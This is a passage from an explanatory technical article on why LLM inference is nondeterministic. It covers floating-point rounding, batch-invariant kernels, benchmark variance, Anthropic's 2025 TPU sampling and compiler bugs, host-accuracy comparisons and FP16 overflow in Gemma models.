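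Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this by multiplying a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, then multiplying the first row alone. One entry of that row's result differed by 1,669 between the two runs. The matrices held evenly spaced numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, so large positive and negative products nearly cancelled. The 4,096 products in each sum have absolute values totaling about 2 billion, while the exact results are at most about 1.7 million in absolute value. The difference is less than one part in a million of the 2 billion, well within the probabilistic estimate √n·u for FP32 rounding error, but it is at least 0.1% of the result itself.

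Normalization, matrix products and attention all contain long sums whose order can change. RMSNorm, for example, adds up the squares of a vector's entries. In a large batch, each core can process whole vectors. When a batch is too small to keep every core busy, a fast kernel splits each vector's sum among several cores and adds the partial totals at the end. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the BF16 sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 is 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first and exactly 1 otherwise.

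Matrix multiplication kernels divide the output into rectangular tiles, and each core computes the full sums for its own tile. A 1,024 by 1,024 output has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep every core busy, so the kernel may split individual sums across cores. For very small batches, it may switch to a different hardware instruction, which can add the products in a different order.

Attention is the hardest case because its sums run over all earlier tokens, whose keys and values the server stores in the KV cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. It needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones if it handles them separately, but only four if it processes all 128 together. The order of addition therefore depends on how the server divided the text. When the model writes one token at a time, there is also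 little parallel work, so fast kernels split the sum over the cache, for example 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250. The number of pieces can depend on the batch.

To fix this, He wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. They always use the same tile size and instruction, and they update the cache before attention starts, so old and new tokens form one sequence. They split long sums into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces, so 1,000 entries become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The rounding errors are no smaller with these kernels, but they are the same every time.

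### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them continued that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight wrote "New York City", both of which are correct. The other differences arose later in the text.

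With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same, but generating them was slower. On one GPU, a server running the smaller Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard settings of vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42.

### How a tiny error becomes a different text

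Most kernels keep their running totals in FP32, so two orders of addition may give totals that differ by only one part in ten million. Rounding to BF16 usually removes this difference. Occasionally, though, the two totals round to neighboring BF16 numbers, which differ by 0.4% to 0.8%. This happens to roughly one result in 40,000 to 80,000. A model with 8 billion parameters computes around a million such results per token, so many of them differ, and the differences pass through the later blocks to the logits.

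Softmax probabilities change smoothly with logit errors, and mid-range probabilities change the most, as in LAMP's rule for attention scores. A logit error of 0.125 moves a 50% probability by about three percentage points and a 99% probability by only 0.12 points.

At temperature zero, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, so a small error in the logits can switch the token. Suppose the top logit leads the runner-up by m. Errors that shrink this gap by less than m have no effect, and errors that shrink it by more produce a different token. The condition number of this step is therefore zero except at a tie, where no finite condition number exists because an arbitrarily small change can switch the token. Classical analysis can bound the error in the logits, but whether the token changes also depends on m, which varies with the prompt.

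Yuan and colleagues recorded one such flip in BF16. In one run, the model assigned a probability of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have". In another, it assigned 46.64% to "know" and 46.65% to "have", and continued with "have". The first pair of probabilities implies a logit difference of 0.125, exactly one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32. In the second run the two logits were apparently equal and a tie-breaking rule chose "have", so a difference of a single BF16 step between the runs was enough to change the output.

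Once one token differs, every later step starts from a different input, and nothing forces the two texts to converge again. Suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of differing from the reference text. The chance that 1,000 tokens all match is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, so the texts diverge 63% of the time. The chance of divergence is about 10% over 100 tokens, and over 10,000 tokens divergence is practically certain.

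The risk of divergence is concentrated at a few tokens. If it were a constant 0.001 per token, about 97 of the 1,000 Feynman answers would have diverged within the first 102 tokens, but none did. The eight answers that diverged early all did so at the same point, where two continuations were close in probability.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities instead of comparing text. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16, on four types of GPU from NVIDIA and Huawei, and repeated each test 50 times while other exam questions shared the batch. Across the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and only about 1% varied by five percentage points or more. Almost all the large variations were in probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The logits varied by similar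 amounts at every probability, so softmax accounts for the pattern.

The variation was also similar across all the models and GPUs, and across versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models are less stable on benchmarks because they more often face close choices or write longer answers, not because their arithmetic is noisier. Someone could therefore estimate a model's instability from the probabilities in a single run. Each test used only one GPU, so the results leave out errors that arise when several GPUs combine their partial sums.

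### How much benchmark scores move

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects benchmark accuracy. They tested two reasoning models, which write long intermediate steps before answering, and two ordinary chat models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and three levels of the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Each model answered greedily in 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points.

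| Model | Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | AIME'24 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | MATH500 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
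| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) | AIME'24 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The paper's claim that accuracy can vary by up to 9% comes from the 9.15, which is a standard deviation, so the best and worst setups were further apart than that. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. Thirty fair coin flips would vary by about 9.1 points, so this model's greedy runs in BF16 varied about as much as random guesses at even odds. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model varied by only one point.

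The generated text changed far more often than the scores. On MATH500, the Qwen-based reasoning model gave at least two different texts for 99.6% of the problems in BF16, 86% in FP16 and 5.8% in FP32. The length of its answers on AIME'24 had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens in BF16, which is a problem for research on shortening reasoning.

The points where outputs diverged are consistent with rounding errors flipping near-ties between the top two tokens. FP16's unit roundoff is one eighth of BF16's, so if the gaps between the top two logits are spread fairly evenly near zero, FP16 should flip one eighth as many tokens. For the two reasoning models, outputs diverged on average five to ten times later in FP16 than in BF16 on all five benchmarks. With the Qwen-based model on MATH500, the average point of divergence moved from about token 65 in BF16 to token 395 in FP16.

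Running everything in FP32 nearly removes the problem, but it doubles the memory and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before its matrix multiplication, so all the arithmetic is in FP32. Rounding the weights to BF16 doesn't harm reproducibility, because every run uses the same rounded weights. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers diverged, but it keeps the slower FP32 arithmetic. The order of addition can also still change, so LayerCast makes flips rare but doesn't rule them out as batch-invariant kernels do. Even in full FP32, the Llama-based reasoning model produced differing texts for about 30% of the hard LiveCodeBench problems.

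The effect of batch size is not settled. Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found slightly less variation in larger ones. Fu and colleagues changed only the other prompts in the batch, whereas Yuan and colleagues compared runs across GPU types and GPU counts.

A model's accuracy can stay steady while many of its answers change. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, ran GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, greedily at three levels of server load. They used SGLang, another open-source serving program, with its standard settings. Load alone changed the text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's response on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the numbers were 484 and 16. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% for Qwen and between 94.6% and 94.9% for Llama, because about as many answers became right as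 became wrong.

A single greedy run can't show that one model beats another by a fraction of a point on a test of this size, or by a few problems on AIME. Yuan and colleagues recommend either many runs with random sampling and error bars, or FP32 for a single greedy run. They also found that average scores from random sampling varied between setups, and they attribute most of this variation to limited precision. That is hard to establish from their data. For AIME'24 they drew 16 answers to each of 30 problems, and chance alone could give 480 answers a standard deviation of up to 2.3 points, which is more than the largest they measured there, 1.9.

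### Should a model give identical answers at all?

The main argument for bitwise determinism, where every run on the same input produces the same bits, is that any difference in output can be traced to a change. If an engineer changes a server and gets a different answer, the server change caused it. Outsiders can also check a company's claim about an output by running the same model again. Determinism also helps reinforcement learning, which can collapse when training and sampling round differently.

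Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* against making a single fixed answer per prompt the default goal, because a language model defines a probability distribution over answers and a single answer hides most of it. In their experiments, relying on one greedy answer made models look more reliable than they were when the researchers reworded the prompts. It also missed rare unsafe answers that appeared only in repeated sampling. Methods that sample several lines of reasoning and compare the results performed worse when every line had to be the same.

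These are good reasons not to judge a model by one greedy answer, but they don't justify accepting rounding noise. Joshi and colleagues themselves separate deliberate sampling from the variation that batching causes. A deterministic server can still sample at random by using a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. Different seeds then give different answers, each of them repeatable. Rounding noise is a poor substitute for sampling because it hardly ever picks a token with 30% probability over one with 60%, whereas sampling does so regularly. It also changes with server traffic.

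Joshi and colleagues are more persuasive about what to prioritize. They distinguish bit-identical outputs from two weaker goals, a stable distribution of answers and a stable meaning. For estimating how often a model fails, the stable distribution is what matters, and bit-identical outputs add nothing. Determinism also doesn't make an answer correct, because a server that loses the most likely token by mixing two precisions could lose it the same way every time.

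### Deterministic modes in serving software

Both major open-source servers now offer batch-invariant modes, but neither turns them on by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta feature that works on recent NVIDIA GPUs, AMD's Instinct chips and some Intel processors, and lists tested models from about a dozen families. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* documents a similar option that supports seeded random sampling.

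Speed is still the main obstacle to deterministic inference. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's developers reported an average slowdown of 34% on fixed sets of 256 requests. With live traffic on four GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per token as its standard mode, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The largest slowdowns occurred when servers could not keep up with their queues. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that when one user asks for a deterministic answer, the whole batch has to use the slow kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in its test.

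Several research systems now avoid most of this slowdown. Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes the few values that the server uses to choose among them, so the choice no longer depends on the batch. It took 4% to 17% longer per token than the standard mode, but operators have to tune it for their traffic. LLM-42 generates text with the fast kernels, checks it using a fixed order of addition, and goes back wherever the two results differ. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and layout, so that ordinary kernels add in the same order each time. DeepSeek built its own batch-invariant kernels for training and serving its V4 models, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their overhead as minimal.

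New kernels can bring the problem back. Programmers have begun to use AI agents to write faster kernels, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) confirmed that 19 of 83 published AI-written kernels broke batch invariance. An automatic check during generation raised the share that passed from 67.6% to 91.9% and kept most of the speed gain.

Customers of commercial services have less control. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only "mostly deterministic" results, and the company provides a code that changes when it alters its servers. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that answers can vary even when the seed and code match. Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature setting for Claude Fable 5.2, so they can't ask for greedy decoding.

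## How Claude's most likely token went missing

Rounding noise changes a greedy answer only when two tokens are nearly tied, so the replacement is about as good as the original. But a rounding error can also remove a token that leads by a wide margin, if two steps of a program need the same highest score but compute it at different precisions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes such an error on the servers that run its Claude models.

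The postmortem mainly explains three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse for some users in August and early September 2025. Anthropic exposed one of them while fixing a rounding error it had found in December 2024, though none of the three was itself a rounding error.

### How two steps can disagree about the top token

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. The rounding error occurred on the TPUs, in the code that selects the next token. This code uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their probabilities reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The code must first sort the tokens by probability, and because a Claude model is spread across tens of chips or more, the chips have to exchange data to sort them.

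In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that the TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The program computed the probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works in FP32. To save time, XLA, the compiler that translates programs into TPU instructions, may run some operations in FP32, which a setting called xla_allow_excess_precision permits by default. So operations that should have found the same top token ran at different precisions and sometimes found different ones.

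Suppose token A has a logit of 20.02 and token B has a logit of 20.05. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so both logits round to 20. A step that looks for the highest logit in BF16 finds a tie and, under a common convention, picks the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, say A. A step that works in FP32 picks B. If the program keeps only A after the BF16 step and then looks for B among the tokens it kept, B is missing.

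Choosing A here would do no harm, because its probability is 49% to B's 51%. But the same mismatch can also remove a token that is clearly the most likely. Suppose one step finds the maximum score and the next deletes every token that scores below it. In exact arithmetic, the top token always survives. But suppose the top logit is 20.10 and the runner-up's is 15. If the first step runs in BF16, it returns a maximum of 20.125. If the second runs in FP32, it compares 20.10 with 20.125 and deletes the top token along with all the others. The model's next token then depends on how the program handles an empty list.

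Both steps are accurate by the usual standard. Rounding 20.10 to 20.125 is a relative error of 0.12%, within BF16's unit roundoff of 0.4%. Rounding to nearest also never reverses the order of two numbers, although it can make them equal. A program that used BF16 for both steps would therefore always keep at least one token. For logits between 16 and 32, that token would be at most 0.125 below the true maximum and have at least 88% of the top token's probability. The classical bounds limit each number's error, but this kind of filter works only if two numbers are identical.

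BF16 is also too coarse for the top-p threshold. Between 0.5 and 1, adjacent BF16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so a threshold of 0.999 would round to 1. Adding a token probability of 0.001 to a running total above 0.5 would not change the total.

### The workaround and the compiler bug

Anthropic's December 2024 workaround covered temperature zero. In August 2025, its engineers traced the mismatch to the XLA setting and wrote a short program that reproduced it, though the compiler was behaving as intended. Anthropic then rewrote its sampling code to remove the mismatch and deleted the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. It released these changes on August 25 or 26; the postmortem gives both dates.

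Removing the workaround exposed a different fault that it had been hiding by accident. To save time, the servers used approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens but can make mistakes among the least likely of them. On the TPUs it sometimes returned entirely wrong results, but only at some batch sizes and with some model configurations. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, and on the TPUs the fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after the top-k operation, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

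Anthropic classifies this fault as a miscompilation, meaning that the compiler turned a correct program into wrong instructions. A rounding error gives a number close to the exact answer, whereas this fault produced a wrong list of top tokens. The other two faults of August 2025 were not rounding errors either.

| Fault | Cause | Type | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped top token, December 2024 | Steps in BF16 and FP32 disagreed | Rounding error | Not named |
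| Wrong top-k results, from August 25 or 26, 2025 | Fault in the XLA compiler for TPUs | Compiler bug | Haiku 3.5 confirmed; Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 suspected |
| Misrouted requests, from August 5, 2025 | Short requests went to servers for very long prompts | Routing bug | Sonnet 4 |
| Corrupted output, from August 25, 2025 | Wrong configuration of TPU servers | Configuration error | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |

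The corrupted output included Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions and obvious syntax errors in code.

Anthropic confirmed the top-k fault only on Haiku 3.5, and withdrew the new code from that model on September 4. It withdrew the code from Opus 3 on September 12 because user complaints about that model matched the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there as a precaution. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), stated on September 12 that the issue had affected Opus 3. The postmortem five days later listed Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 only as models that the fault could have affected.

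Anthropic published no rate for the dropped tokens or the top-k fault, but it reported that the routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.

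### Why the tests looked normal

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and deploys it to a small group of users. These checks did not reveal the degradation that users were reporting. Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that grades only the final answer gives full credit to a response that contains one wrong word but still reaches the right answer.

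A rare fault also has little effect on an average. A fault that hits 1% of requests can lower a score by at most one point, or by 0.8 points if 80% of the affected answers would otherwise have been right. A test of 1,000 questions at 80% accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.26 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points. The difference between two such tests, one before a change and one after, has a margin of 3.5 points. Reducing that to one point would take about 12,000 questions for each version.

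Testing a model on the same questions before and after a change makes a change in accuracy easier to detect. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. The margin of error is larger for the wider population because it includes the luck of which questions the test contains. Comparing results on one fixed set removes that source of error, and a paired test uses this by counting the answers that changed, though the randomness of the model's own answers remains.

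Checking the tokens directly would be far more sensitive than measuring accuracy. If a fault dropped the top token once in every 10,000 tokens, about 5% of 500-token answers would contain an error. If the model recovered in nine out of ten of those answers, accuracy would fall by at most half a point, which a test of 1,000 questions can't detect. But those 1,000 answers would contain 500,000 tokens and about 50 errors. At temperature zero, a program could compare each chosen token's FP32 logit with the highest one and report every token that was more than one BF16 step below it. A correct server should produce almost no such tokens.

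Even this check could miss the top-k fault, which depended on batch size, because a test server with different traffic from the production servers might never trigger it. An engineer who repeated a prompt from a complaint could get a good answer. Thinking Machines Lab showed that ordinary rounding also depends on the batch, so a change in the text between runs was not enough to show a fault.

Anthropic's privacy rules made the faults harder to investigate because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.

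### What Anthropic changed, and what went wrong later

Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, which its engineers had found during the investigation was no longer prohibitively slow. They also moved some more operations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency. Anthropic warned that the corrected code could include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, so a few users might need to adjust their top-p setting.

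Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably separate working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems. The production tests would address the routing bug in particular, because a test on a separate server doesn't go through the production routing. The company also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

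Anthropic's later incidents had other causes. In January 2026, mismatched server configurations caused about two hours of errors and degraded service for users of Opus 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026). In March and April 2026, users again complained of worse answers, now in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces these complaints to three product changes and rules out the servers that run the model as a cause. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its answers short.

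The tests missed these problems too. The instruction to write short answers passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic removed it after later running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. So evaluations can miss a degradation that affects every request if they don't include the tasks where it shows.

### Comparing one model across hosts

Outsiders can't check Claude's servers against a correct copy, because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights. They can run this check on models with public weights. Many companies host the same open model, each with its own chips, software and number formats, and their customers often can't tell whether a bad answer comes from the model or the host.

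The Chinese company Moonshot AI built a test for this after users complained about its Kimi K2 model on other companies' servers. The test sends 4,000 requests to each host and checks the model's tool calls, which are structured requests to run an outside program. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that have the required format. An F1 score measures how well the host matches Moonshot's own service on whether each request leads to a tool call.

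Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists November 2025 results for the K2-0905 version of the model. Schema accuracy was 100% on Moonshot's service and at five other hosts, but between 72% and 73% at four. When Moonshot compared its own service with itself, the F1 score averaged only 84% because the model samples at random, so Moonshot accepts any host above 80%. A rounding problem that changed a few percent of the decisions would pass.

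The low schema scores probably have little to do with rounding. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that K2-0905 made 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The vLLM server had left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, inserted stray text where an earlier message was empty, and rejected tool calls whose identifiers were slightly off. After repairs to the prompt format, 1,007 of 1,325 calls (76%) were valid. Most of the remaining failures seem to have occurred because vLLM, unlike Moonshot's service, did not prevent the model from calling tools that the request didn't offer.

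Moonshot AI has since replaced this test with a broader one, released with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that many of the bad scores came from wrong sampling settings, which the new test checks first. The new test also includes the competition problems of AIME 2025, because long answers reveal "quantization degradation that short benchmarks hide". The full test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

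The research firm Artificial Analysis compares hosts with its own deployment of the official weights. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the comparison in August, the main causes of low scores were limits on answer length and poor handling of tool calls. Some hosts of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a tool-calling test, against 37% for the reference. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. According to its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the firm repeats each of three tests 3 to 25 times and treats a host as different only if the 95% confidence interval excludes the reference. The methodology lists quantization as a possible cause of low scores on hard reasoning questions.

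*Token Arena* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about number formats. It compared 19 deployments of gpt-oss-120b, of which 13 used BF16 and six were labeled FP8 or "Turbo". On a similarity score where 100 means output like that of a BF16 reference, the BF16 group averaged 99.7 and the FP8 and Turbo group averaged 92.1. The FP8 and Turbo group also scored 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 9 points lower on AIME 2025. The MATH-500 gap is too large to be chance, given 500 questions for each of the six deployments.

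Rounding may not be the whole explanation, because hosts that sell a cheaper or faster version may also change other settings. OpenAI released most of this model's weights in MXFP4, which has only two significant bits. BF16 can represent those values exactly, and FP8 has enough significant bits for them but less range than BF16. Any rounding loss in the FP8 group would therefore have to come mainly from activations or from the layers that OpenAI left in BF16.

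Even a token-by-token comparison can make a software difference look like a numerical one. *DiFR* (2025) tested five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with 2,000 prompts at temperature zero and scored how far their tokens departed from a reference. The scores varied widely, but two hosts used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference from the reference.

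A cleaner test would give every host the same tokens and compare the probabilities they return, but many hosts don't offer the necessary access. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a paper by an open model's developers, measured speed at five hosts but could not compare quality, because most of its benchmarks need the probability of a given text and several hosts don't provide it.

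## Gemma activations too large for FP16

Some of Google's Gemma models compute values above 65,504, the largest number FP16 can store. Unsloth's *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* (2025), a post by developers of fine-tuning software, reported that activations exceeded this limit in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Activations and gradients became infinite in FP16, but the models worked in BF16, which has a far larger range.

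The limit matters for older GPUs such as NVIDIA's T4, V100 and RTX 20 series, which have fast matrix units for FP16 but none for BF16. Multiplying matrices in FP32 can be four to ten times slower. Unsloth made Gemma 3 usable on these chips by keeping intermediate activations in BF16, multiplying matrices in FP16, and normalizing in FP32. *Extending Bfloat16 Support to GemLite* (Badri, 2025) describes the same problem at Mobius Labs.

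Google's staff have confirmed the problem on the models' discussion pages. In June 2024, in sam-paech's thread *Hallucinations, misspellings etc. Something seems broken?*, a Google employee wrote of Gemma 2 27B that "float16 should not be used for this model". Some complaints in that thread had a cause other than range. Those users got poor answers in BF16 too, apparently because a bug in their software left out one of the model's steps. For Gemma 3, Google replied in LBJ6666's thread *Regarding the issue of errors in inference when converting to float16* that FP16's smaller range can cause "repeated or strange outputs".

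### Where the large values come from

Massive activations are extreme outliers in a trained model's vectors. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing definition, under which a model has massive activations if its largest activation exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. These outliers appear in a few fixed positions of the vector, mostly on the first token or on punctuation.

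Gemma 3 normalizes the output of each attention and feedforward part as well as its input. Owen and colleagues found that in several Gemma models with this design, the largest activation keeps growing from layer to layer. They did not see this in models that normalize only the input. Activations can grow despite the normalization because the model multiplies the normalized vector by learned factors that can be large. Owen and colleagues ran most of their models in FP16 but had to use FP32 for all the Gemma 3 models.

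The large activations in Gemma 3 also shrink considerably when the prompt lacks the token that marks its beginning, so a test that omits this token could miss an overflow that occurs in normal use.

### From infinity to an empty answer

FP16 rounds values of 65,520 and above to infinity, so an entry of 70,000 in the first token's vector would become infinite. RMSNorm then divides the vector by its root mean square, which is also infinite. A finite number divided by infinity is zero, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN ("not a number"), so the normalized vector is all zeros except for one NaN.

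The next matrix multiplication includes that NaN in every sum, even if the weight it multiplies is zero, so every output is NaN. In attention, each later token's score against the first token is then NaN. Softmax divides by a sum that contains this score, so all the attention weights become NaN. One overflow on the first token, where massive activations usually occur, can therefore make the model's output NaN for the whole text.

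Subtraction can also produce a NaN. If the largest attention score is infinite, softmax subtracts infinity from infinity.

The logits end up as NaN too. A program that draws tokens at random and checks the probabilities stops with an error. One that only picks the highest logit may return the first token in the vocabulary, which for Gemma is the padding token, a filler that should never appear in an answer. This probably explains why users of Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 4B got only padding tokens in FP16. Servers usually remove padding tokens from the reply, which would explain the empty answers from Gemma 3 12B in twodaix's thread *Issue with vLLM Deployment of gemma-3-12b-it on Tesla T4*.

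During training, the symptom can instead be a loss of 0.0, which would mean perfect predictions, followed by NaN. This happened with Gemma 3 270M in cbudd's thread *NaNs when fine-tuning*. The user had enabled FP16 in two places and blamed the combination, but another user got NaN logits just by loading the model in FP16.

vLLM has since turned this failure into an error at startup. An error message in *How to run GGUF with vLLM and ROCM*, a forum thread, shows it refusing to load a Gemma 3 text model in FP16 because of "Numerical instability".

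### The vision part of Gemma 4

Gemma 4 converts an image into vectors that the language model processes alongside the text. At the end of this conversion, it multiplies every entry by the square root of the hidden size (the number of entries in each vector). It then subtracts a stored bias and multiplies by a stored scale, which makes the numbers small again.

For a hidden size of 1,152, the square root is 33.94. FP16's largest finite value is 65,504, so multiplying any entry above about 1,930 by 33.94 overflows. The program uses the large number for only one step, but it can't recover the value once it has become infinity.

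The subtraction can overflow even if the multiplication doesn't. *Fix vision fp16 overflow* (wenqiangire-commits, 2026), a proposed change to vLLM, reports stored biases of up to about 54,000. An entry of −354 becomes about −12,000 after scaling, and subtracting 54,000 gives −66,000, which FP16 stores as minus infinity. When asked to describe an image, Gemma 4 31B produced 50 padding tokens, and vLLM logged no warning. The 26B model has the same problem, but the smaller E4B does not because it skips the subtraction. A text-only benchmark wouldn't detect the overflow because it doesn't run this part of the model.

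An image benchmark would run the vision pooler, but someone who saw only the score might mistake the overflow for a weak model. Bluear7878 (2026), in *Fix float16 overflow in Gemma4 vision pooler*, tested Gemma 4 31B on 200 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images. In FP16, all 200 questions produced NaN logits, yet the reported accuracy was 42.0% because the evaluation still counted an answer when every logit was NaN. BF16 scored 91.5%, and FP16 scored 91.0% after Bluear7878 moved the scaling and subtraction to FP32.

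Bluear7878 also proposed a fix that needs no FP32. The original formula is (h√d − b)s, where h is an entry, d is the hidden size, b is the bias and s is the scale. The fix computes (h − b/√d)s√d instead, which is the same in exact arithmetic. With b = 54,000, the program subtracts only about 1,591 and never forms the large intermediate number h√d.

### Clamping and the conversion trap

Gemma 4's language part can overflow too. Its feedforward layers multiply two vectors entry by entry, and two entries of 256 are enough to overflow FP16 because their product is 65,536. Unsloth removed its FP16 patches for Gemma 4 in early April 2026 because the model was stable in initial tests. Reinforcement learning then crashed at the second step on the two smallest models. *Add Gemma-4 float16 UNSLOTH_FORCE_FLOAT32 patches for GRPO stability* (danielhanchen, 2026) traced the crash on one of them to an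 infinity in the first layer during step 1, when the reported reward still looked normal.

The patch computes the product in FP32 and clamps it, replacing anything above 65,280 with 65,280 and anything below −65,280 with −65,280. The obvious limit would be FP16's maximum, 65,504, but that fails if the program later converts the number to BF16 and back:

1. BF16 numbers just below 65,536 are 256 apart, so the nearest choices for 65,504 are 65,280 and 65,536.
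2. 65,504 is only 32 below 65,536, so it rounds up.
3. FP16 cannot store 65,536, so converting back gives infinity.

The four largest FP16 numbers, from 65,408 to 65,504, all become infinite when converted to BF16 and back. For 65,504, the first conversion has a relative error of only 0.05%, well within BF16's unit roundoff. The largest number that both formats can store exactly is 65,280.

The patch also replaces any infinity or NaN that still appears after the following matrix multiplication. Its first version turned infinities into 65,280. A later commit used zero instead, because 65,280 would overwhelm the other numbers in the vector, which are around 1 after normalization.

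Clamping removes the visible symptom but can leave a very large error. If the true value is 130,000, the clamped value is about 50% too small, and the program keeps running normally. In one 100-step training run of the smallest Gemma 4 model, the patch caught 1,224 overflows, while the rewards stayed within the usual variation between random seeds. In a separate comparison, the average reward was 1.14 with the patch in FP16 and 1.21 in BF16. With one run of each, this difference could easily be chance, but the experiment can't rule out a small loss.

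Whether massive activations can be replaced with zero depends on the model. Owen and colleagues set the massive activations in the residual stream to zero at the layer where they first appeared. This raised Gemma 3 4B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 6.88 to 172, but Gemma 3 12B's only from 5.49 to 5.52. Replacing them with their averages barely changed perplexity in either model. In some models, then, massive activations act as large constants that the network needs.

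### Underflow and loss scaling

Training in FP16 can also fail because gradients are too small. The smallest positive FP16 number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a gradient of 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero. If a weight's gradient rounds to zero at every step, the weight never changes. These zeros are harder to detect than infinite gradients because many gradients really are zero.

Micikevicius and colleagues described the standard remedy, loss scaling, in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017). A gradient measures how much the loss changes when a weight changes, so multiplying the loss by 1,024 multiplies every gradient by 1,024. A gradient of 10⁻⁸ becomes about 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can store. The program then converts the gradients to FP32 and divides them by 1,024 before updating the weights.

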